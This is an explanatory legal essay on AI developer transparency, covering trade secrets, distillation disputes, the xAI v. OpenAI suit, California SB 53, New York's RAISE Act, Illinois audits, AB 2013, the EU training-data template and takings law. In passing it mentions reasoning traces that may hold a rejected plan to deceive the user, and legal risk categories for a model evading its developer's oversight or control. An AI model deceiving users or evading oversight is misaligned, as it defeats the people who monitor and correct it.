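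Facts that companies have stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* also notes that developers of several of the largest systems no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or how long training took.

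### Competition

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method when it released the model in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as the reasons. Three years earlier, the company had published the size and data mixture of GPT-3.

Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This may be true of many of the 27, but because Anthropic gave the same explanation for all of them, outsiders can't tell which disclosures would help a rival.

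Google's answers were more specific. It argued that the number of calculations used in training, combined with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of the training data, could show competitors how the model works. This concern is reasonable, because engineers can infer more from several figures together than from any one alone. It is also hard to refute, because a company could make the same argument about almost any fact.

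Disclosure follows commercial interest to some extent. Companies were least open about computing power for the models that outsiders believe took the most computation to train. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, which help sell the models, but only four published results from pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear that reporting risks would expose them to lawsuits from customers whom the model harms.

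### Copyright suits over training data

Authors and publishers can use a list of training sources to judge whether they have grounds to sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over pirated copies of their books. Wan and colleagues think such litigation discourages companies from describing their data. The company explanations they report do not mention litigation, but a company that feared copyright suits would be unlikely to say so publicly. Google cites the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it.

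Fear of copyright suits seems to explain only part of what companies withhold. Eight companies earned no points for data properties, so they withheld even the size and language mix of their data. Those facts would not help a novelist show that a developer had copied her book. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although a company has little reason to fear a copyright suit over material it has paid to use. Competition, or confidentiality clauses in the licences, would explain these omissions better.

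Secrecy also gives a developer limited protection once a suit is under way, because a court can order the developer to let the other side inspect the data in confidence. Secrecy mainly helps the developer by keeping some copyright owners from learning enough to sue. That benefit is not the kind of value that makes information a trade secret, though a detailed list of sources would often be valuable to competitors as well. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. The case had reached a federal appeals court when Law360 published *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

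### Theft and misuse

Security is a strong reason to withhold weights but a weaker reason to withhold most other information. Google told Wan and colleagues that publishing figures on computation could lead to security vulnerabilities through reverse engineering. Yet eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they prevent theft of their weights, which seems more sensitive than how much computation they used. The researchers think a company can describe such measures in general terms with little or no loss of security.

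Protection against misuse is harder to separate from competition for reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of these steps and withheld the original. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the traces for signs of manipulation. The company said monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make the traces presentable, so the raw text might be unsuitable for users.

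DeepSeek published the full reasoning traces of its R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic also showed raw traces at first, but began summarising the longer ones with Claude 4 that May. Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries the same month. Anthropic's documentation gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. Rivals can also learn more from traces than from answers alone, because a model trained on traces can pick up the method as well as the result. But summaries leave outside researchers with less evidence, since they may omit, for example, a plan to deceive the user that appears in the trace and is then rejected.

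### The cost of reporting

Companies had four weeks to prepare a report for the index, with up to two more on request. One company that declined to prepare a report said its team was too busy. Some information is also hard to collect. Google pointed out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects, and IBM and Writer said they lacked information about how business customers use their models.

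Cost is still a poor explanation for secrecy at the largest companies. Writer and AI21 Labs have far fewer staff and less money than Google, Amazon or Meta, but scored much higher on transparency. AI21 Labs did not publish estimates of the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2025, though it evidently knew how to produce them, since it had published them in 2024.

Effort does affect the scores, however. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources. Companies that wrote their own could add unpublished information, and those willing to take part were probably already more open. Some gaps in the index may therefore exist because nobody at the company took the trouble to write the information down.

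### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for *Fortune*, described a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

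If the facts are as Anthropic describes them, it has a good claim for breach of contract, though enforcing a judgment against companies in China could be difficult. A trade secret claim is less certain. Anthropic shows Claude's answers to any customer who asks, so an individual answer is not secret, and the law allows competitors to reverse engineer a product. A developer would have to argue that the secret is the capability behind the answers and that the rival obtained it by improper means. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities may count as improper means because it is a form of misrepresentation.

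*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives this argument some support. The defendants used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a free public website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database they came from, even though each quote was publicly available. A distiller, however, ends up with a different model that behaves similarly, perhaps only on some tasks, rather than a copy of the weights, and a court could see this as ordinary reverse engineering.

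Copyright would do little to help developers prevent distillation if, as the US Copyright Office maintains, it does not cover most of what AI generates. Developers who object to distillation are also in an awkward position, because many trained their own models on published work without permission and defend the practice as lawful.

While the law is unsettled, a developer's safest course is to make its model harder to copy. The developer can block suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer can ask, and show less of the model's reasoning. These measures also restrict researchers who study the model from outside.

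### xAI v. OpenAI

Developers have also sued when staff left for a rival. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She found that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

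The case centred on Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. In its new complaint, xAI added that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to discuss his work for his previous employer. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking someone to talk about past work is not encouraging theft. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets about its Grok chatbot or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, explains that the complaint described at most passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the federal Defend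 Trade Secrets Act.

In July xAI filed a notice of appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. OpenAI argued that xAI had sued to discourage staff from joining a competitor, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). A few days earlier, Apple had filed its own trade secret suit against OpenAI.

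A related criminal case could still affect the dispute. The FBI has been trying to prove that Li stole trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. In *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a post by the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, Tishler argues that if the FBI succeeds and xAI keeps its civil suit alive, the main question would become what OpenAI knew and when.

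Even then, xAI would have to show that OpenAI had used the secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, this is likely to be among the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen training method may leave no recognisable mark on the finished model. The best evidence would be in the rival's code and training records, which the plaintiff cannot see unless its complaint survives long enough for the court to order disclosure.

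A developer cannot count on a lawsuit to undo a leak. Its engineers may take their general skills to a competitor, and California makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Weak legal protection can also encourage secrecy, because it gives developers a practical reason to tell fewer people inside and outside the company.

### How much the law explains

Trade secret law strengthens the commercial motive for secrecy, because a developer can lose protection by publishing a method or guarding it too loosely, but not by withholding too much. A company lawyer who is unsure whether a figure matters will probably advise against publishing it.

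All 13 companies are based in countries that accept the same minimum rules on trade secrets through the World Trade Organization, yet their transparency scores range from 14 to 95. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, IBM earned every point, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores differ more because of how much each company prioritizes transparency than because of industry-wide pressures.

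A company's priorities may depend on its business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards, so its methods are probably worth less to a rival than OpenAI's. IBM also sells to businesses, which take on some of the legal risk of any model they build into a product. It contrasts Granite with models trained on pirated data in its advertising, so openness is part of its sales pitch. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on inputs as the others. The developers closest to the frontier differed much less on inputs, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earning at most three of the 34 points. Shared commercial pressure seems to explain those companies' scores better than the researchers' conclusion allows.

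Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta gave up any trade secret in their model weights by releasing them, but each earned only one of the five points for data properties, for stating the size of its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires of open-source AI. These developers cannot be withholding the data to keep rivals from getting the released model. They may fear copyright suits or want to keep secret how they will build their next model, but the available evidence cannot distinguish between these motives.

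Developers can fully disclose their AI systems without any change in trade secret law. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. Weakening trade secret protection would not by itself make a reluctant company publish anything. Trade secret law gives a company remedies against people who take its information, but even without those remedies, the company can keep the information to itself unless another law requires disclosure.

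## Laws that require AI companies to publish information

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on SB 53. All three laws require large developers to publish safety documents but let them redact trade secrets. Other laws, in California and the European Union, require summaries of training data. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish a detailed account of their business.

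### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with less revenue that trained an equally powerful model would have to publish only basic facts about it.

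The safety information covers only catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would probably fall outside the definition, even if the total harm were large.

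SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. Its penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 dropped these provisions and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties.

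### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. California (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must address:

- how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies when its assessments find such a risk;
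- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs new disclosures;
- its security measures against theft of, or tampering with, unreleased weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that makes staff follow these processes;
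- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every developer's report must include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the longer document that many companies already publish with a new model.

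These requirements cover little of the information that companies guard most closely. Neither document has to state the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the contents of the training data or the training method. The report needs only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave out the test questions and detailed scores. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered are "basically already doing these things". That is truer of the frameworks than of risk test results, which most companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index had not published when they released their models.

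SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The rule limits selective omission, because a summary that reported four reassuring tests but left out an alarming fifth could be misleading even if every sentence in it was true.

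### What a developer may redact

Under SB 53, a developer may redact information when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

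The developer described in the first section filters dangerous biology out of its training data using a classifier, a score threshold and a list of exempt journals. The filter is a safeguard against catastrophic risk, so the framework should cover it. The company could write out the full rule, black out the threshold and the list, and note that the missing passage gives numerical settings that would save a competitor months of experiments. Readers would then know what kind of information was missing and could judge whether the reason for withholding it was plausible.

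The company could also write one sentence: "We filter our training data to reduce hazardous biological knowledge." This arguably describes how the company approaches the safeguard, which is all the statute requires, and it contains nothing to redact. Readers would learn less from it than from the redacted version. No note would explain what is missing and, if nobody at the company wrote a fuller version for the framework, there would be no unredacted text to keep for five years. SB 53 regulates redactions much more closely than vagueness, which gives a company that wants to avoid questions a reason to be vague.

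Protecting trade secrets is only one reason a developer might leave details out of its framework. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. This gives it a reason to promise "appropriate evaluations", which is a hard promise to break, instead of a named test before every release, which is easier to miss and easy for an outsider to check. A framework with no redactions may therefore still omit a great deal, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

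The redaction rule does not specify who may read the unredacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, and the requirement to keep it for five years would make little sense if nobody could. But the attorney general would first need grounds for suspicion, and the best evidence that a redaction was unnecessary is usually the redacted text itself.

### New York's change of course

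New York's legislature at first gave officials access that California's law does not provide. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, let developers redact trade secrets from the published safety protocol. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy redacted "only to the extent required by federal law", so trade secrecy alone would not have been a reason to withhold anything from them. Developers would also have had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them.

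The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that follows California's almost word for word. It removed officials' express right to the unredacted protocol and the requirement to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. Articles on RAISE from 2025 are therefore unreliable guides to the current law. The codified text, New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, still contained the new redaction rule in October 2026.

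| | California SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, current | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret redactions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explanation of redactions | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Unredacted text kept for | 5 years | Life of the model plus 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; audit report, life of the model plus 5 |
| Express right to see it | None | Attorney general and homeland security division | None | Outside auditor |
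| Highest penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | Replaced March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

Although the amendment reduced transparency in some ways, it added a duty to explain redactions and kept some differences from California's law. Both states require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but a California framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York one has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless calls the required frameworks identical. A court could read New York's wording as a limit on how vague a framework can be, but it is unclear whether one would, because the law takes effect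 only on 1 January 2027.

New York could also regain some of the lost access by regulation. The amended act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider further reporting or publication rules, including one that requires developers to send it their frameworks. The act does not specify whether such a rule could cover the unredacted versions. A developer would surely argue that it could not, because the legislature had just removed that power.

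The attorney general could also argue that the penalty clause applies to unnecessary redactions. The clause covers a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework with such redactions is arguably not compliant. New York will at least have staff who could make this argument. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and large developers must register with the new office by the day the law takes effect.

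### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, copies California's redaction rule. From 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published, but may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, take no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement.

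The auditor checks compliance with the redaction rule, among other provisions, and could report that a developer had redacted more than necessary. State officials see less than the auditor because the developer sends them the same redacted audit report that it publishes, and the redactions remain even if officials ask for access. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain one even though these provisions give them only redacted copies.

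### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could override all of these state laws through what lawyers call pre-emption. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, produced a House draft that would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

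Pre-emption was still an open question at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a trade association's campaign for a single set of national rules, after technology companies had lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut. By then, Congress was considering a federal floor, meaning minimum requirements that states could normally exceed.

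The executive branch could also challenge a state law in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in the summer of 2026 that the executive branch had not challenged California's or New York's law. The firm thought Illinois's law was more open to challenge because it requires annual audits.

### Hattingh's criticism and remedies

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticised the redaction rules while they were still bills. He accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets that the law has good reason to protect, but objects that the bills settled every conflict between secrecy and safety in favour of secrecy.

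A lawful redaction can still remove what the public most needs to know. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient method of testing for dangerous capabilities, which any competitor could reconstruct from the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. Readers would then know that the model had passed a test but could not judge whether the test was any good.

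Hattingh also expects companies to overclaim by redacting information that is not a trade secret but that they want to hide for other reasons. If nobody can contest a false claim, it has the same effect as a valid one.

Events since then have strengthened Hattingh's criticism. When he wrote, the bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan would have let the attorney general request the unredacted protocol. He thought even this power was weak, because officials had no duty to use it and no instructions about what to do with the protocol once they had it. New York has since dropped the power, and the Illinois act gives the unredacted material to an auditor instead. Hattingh doubted that auditors would help much with ambiguous trade secret claims. The developer chooses them, they have many other things to check, and deciding whether something is a trade secret takes evidence and legal argument.

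He proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the same passage on other grounds, such as public safety. The second is for a legislature to list items that always stay secret, such as weights, and items that never do.

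The other change is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions to the attorney general with reasons. If the attorney general found one unjustified, the developer could respond and suggest another way to convey the information. The developer would then publish the corrected document. Legislators could make the review compulsory or optional, or give it to an independent body.

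Hattingh considers the exception the more important of the two, partly because it affects later laws. Under the US Constitution, a company may have a claim for compensation if the government destroys a trade secret that the company reasonably expected to keep. A statute that protects trade secrets without exception helps create that expectation.

### The case for the present rule

Defenders of the present rule can argue that wrongly ordering publication is a worse mistake than allowing too much redaction. A developer that redacts too much can still publish the full text later, but competitors worldwide will permanently have any secret it is forced to publish. An attorney general's office may know little about what would help a rival laboratory, and an appeal can prevent the damage only if publication waits for the outcome.

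Collecting every large developer's unredacted framework in one government office would also create a target for thieves. The frameworks might describe how each company secures its model weights, although the office would not hold the weights themselves.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This supports starting with laws like SB 53 rather than detailed safety standards, but it does not help much in choosing between redaction rules.

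The hardest objection to answer seems to be that companies could avoid Hattingh's exception by writing less. His clause applies to redactions, and he counts it as an advantage that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include and how to phrase it. A developer that feared losing a trade secret under the clause could leave the secret out of the framework from the start. The exception might then lead to documents that have fewer redactions but are vaguer. To prevent this, a legislature would have to specify how much detail each topic requires, as New York begins to do with the words "in detail".

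The review procedure is easier to defend. Confidential review preserves the trade secret, so the only risk to an honest company is a leak. A company that redacts too much would have to justify its redactions to a reviewer who could read the redacted text. New York's legislature had already voted for part of this procedure once.

### Precedents in chemicals and fracking

Hattingh notes that US companies in other industries often have to justify their trade secret claims to the government. For example, the federal Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires businesses to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release, so that firefighters and neighbours know about them. A company may withhold a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret, but must still publish its general class. It must also give the name to the Environmental Protection Agency and explain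 why disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and why rivals could not discover it by reverse engineering. Any member of the public may petition the agency to review the claim.

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas. Several states require them to disclose the chemicals and to justify any they keep secret. Under Wyoming's rules, drilling companies told a state commission which chemicals they used, and the commission agreed to keep many of them confidential. Environmental groups sued for the records. In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the state's Supreme Court held that the trial court had to decide for itself whether the chemicals' identities were trade secrets, rather than simply defer to the commission. It had to use a fairly narrow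 definition from federal freedom of information law.

Other statutes are closer to Hattingh's public-interest exception. He cites a California environmental code that denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data. He also cites Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks, which can require disclosure of information relevant to public health even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would have offered developers some protection from lawsuits in return for publishing information about their products. Developers could have redacted trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to safety.

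The chemical rules work partly because the form has a space for the chemical's name. An official can see at once that the name is missing, and a chemist can say how much a competitor would gain from knowing it. A safety framework covers ten topics in prose and has no such spaces. The comparison suggests that review of redactions would work best for items that a law could define precisely, such as the score at which a developer treats a model as dangerous, or the number of days an outside evaluator had with the model.

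### California's twelve questions about training data

AB 2013, another California law, has required developers since January 2026 to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to people in California, including free ones. There is no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it reaches far more companies than SB 53 does. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics:

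1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the intended purpose of the system;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
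8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

AB 2013 exempts some systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence. It has no exemption for trade secrets, and xAI is challenging it in court partly for that reason.

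As written, AB 2013 is stricter than SB 53 because developers cannot redact their answers to any of its twelve questions. In practice, how much they must disclose depends largely on the meaning of "high-level summary". Six of the questions begin with "whether", and developers can answer most of those with a yes or no. Almost all large language models are trained on copyrighted text and on pages that name people, so a "yes" to the fifth and seventh questions gives readers little new information.

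The question about sources matters most. One developer might answer it with a list of named datasets and suppliers, and another with "publicly available information from the internet". A novelist could use the first answer to decide whether to sue, but not the second. The law is unclear about which answer is sufficient. If the vaguer answer is enough, a developer can comply without revealing a trade secret. That weakens the complaint that the law destroys such secrets, but it also makes the law much less useful to the people it was meant to help.

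The ninth question requires the developer with the biology filter to say that it modified its data and why. The developer could answer that it removed some documents to reduce hazardous knowledge, and still keep the classifier, the threshold and the forty failed versions secret.

### The European Union's template

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for the summaries in July 2025. Summaries for models already on the market by early August 2025 are due by August 2027. The requirement already applies to newer models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

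Developers fill in the same template, which allows for trade secrets by requiring less detail about some kinds of data than others. They must name large public datasets. For data they collected from websites themselves, they must name their crawlers, the programs that gather the pages, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. For data licensed from copyright owners, they need only confirm that licences exist and state the type of content, such as text or images. The template also covers data from users, synthetic data, and the steps taken to respect copyright owners' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

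The form can protect the size of a dataset without any redaction, because the developer only selects a broad range for each type of content. The highest range for text begins at 10 trillion tokens, and competitors would learn almost nothing from seeing a frontier developer select it. California's law also accepts ranges but does not define them.

The European rule requires more disclosure about sources. A publisher can check the list of domains for its own website, and a known pirate library would be easy to spot. However, the list does not show which pages or books the developer took, and it can omit up to 90% of the domains, with small publishers more likely to be left out. The two laws require similarly little disclosure about licensed data. Neither clearly requires a developer to say whom it paid or how much, though suppliers would probably like to know what their competitors received.

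When companies must answer the same narrow questions on a fixed form, their answers are easier to compare than under California's approach, and missing answers are easier to spot. However, developers have little reason to volunteer information the form doesn't require.

### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus for investors, which must contain audited accounts and describe who owns and controls the company, the lawsuits it faces and the risks to its business. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026. The accounts show a developer's total spending on research, but not necessarily the cost of any one model.

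Securities disclosure rules protect investors, so they cover danger to the public only where it could affect the value of the shares. A developer would not have to describe its test for biological risk, but it might have to warn that a disaster involving its model could ruin the company. Developers have much more to fear from the penalties for violating these rules than from those in SB 53. Investors can sue a company over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement, generally without proving intent to deceive. Under the state AI laws, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a misleading safety document.

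The company must also attach its important contracts as exhibits. For a frontier developer, these might include agreements to rent computing power or to sell its models through a cloud provider. Under SEC rules, the company may redact parts of such a contract without asking permission if the information is not material to investors and is of a kind the company treats as private or confidential. It must mark each redaction. SEC staff may ask to see the unredacted exhibit and the company's reasons. If the reasons do not persuade them, they can require the company to refile the exhibit with the redacted passage restored.

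A developer that has promised to spend $30 billion on computing power over five years could probably redact the hourly price of each chip. It could hardly redact the total, because investors would want to know about a commitment of that size, even if the figure would also be useful to competitors. Securities law thus already contains something like both of Hattingh's remedies: an official who can check the redactions, and a class of information that a company must publish even if it would rather keep it secret.

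## Constitutional and treaty limits on forced disclosure

A company can challenge a US disclosure law under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. xAI relies on both amendments in *xAI v. Bonta*, its suit against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Several trade agreements impose a narrower limit by barring governments from demanding the source code of foreign software.

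### Why publishing a trade secret can be a taking

In a typical taking, the government seizes land to build a road. When it orders the publication of a trade secret, it acquires nothing and the property ceases to exist, but the owner's loss can be just as complete. A trade secret gives its owner a right to exclude others from the information, and that right is worthless once the information is on a public website.

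The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), holding that a trade secret recognised by state law is property under the Fifth Amendment. The Court has not since decided another case about the taking of a trade secret, but according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, it still cites *Monsanto* favourably.

The Constitution allows the government to take private property if it pays for it. The usual remedy is therefore compensation afterward, and a company that wants a court to block a disclosure law has to explain why compensation would not be enough. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that California offers no way to claim compensation.

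### Monsanto and the government's promises

Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the US must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit studies of its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such studies. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the agency could publish most safety data and rely on one company's data when considering a competitor's application. Monsanto sued over both changes. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study.

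| Date of submission | What the law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The company could mark trade secrets, and the agency had to keep them confidential | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the agency could publish safety data and use it for other applicants | No |

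For the earliest studies, Monsanto relied on a general federal statute that makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that this statute restrained individual officials and did not promise companies that Congress would never authorise disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the statute did give Monsanto good reason to expect secrecy.

From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto had relied on that guarantee when it submitted its data, and the Court treated the broken guarantee as decisive. The Court saw the company's submissions after 1978 as a voluntary bargain, because Monsanto knew the conditions and submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell its products. The Court also declined to block the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation for any data the government had taken.

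### Philip Morris and the cigarette recipes

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to tell the state what they added to each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it concluded that publication could reduce health risks. The companies already gave the federal government a combined list of ingredients, but that list did not show which ingredients went into which brand.

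The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for the companies in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella gave weight to their long-standing expectation of secrecy and to the value that publication would destroy. He wrote that a state should have to "show more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable trade secrets. xAI quotes that line against California.

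Massachusetts had argued that the companies accepted disclosure by choosing to sell cigarettes there, much as Monsanto had accepted it by registering pesticides. Torruella was not persuaded that the ordinary freedom to sell a lawful product was a government benefit comparable to a pesticide registration. The Supreme Court later took a similar view of selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). This matters for AI because developers need no licence to offer a chatbot in California, so the state cannot easily describe disclosure as a condition of receiving one.

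### The Penn Central factors and a worked example

Courts treat some government actions as takings without weighing the public benefit. These per se takings include seizures of property and rules that remove all of a property's economic value. Judge Bruce Selya, who agreed with the result in *Philip Morris*, saw no reason in principle to exclude trade secrets from this approach. Most judges have been more cautious and have used the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978).

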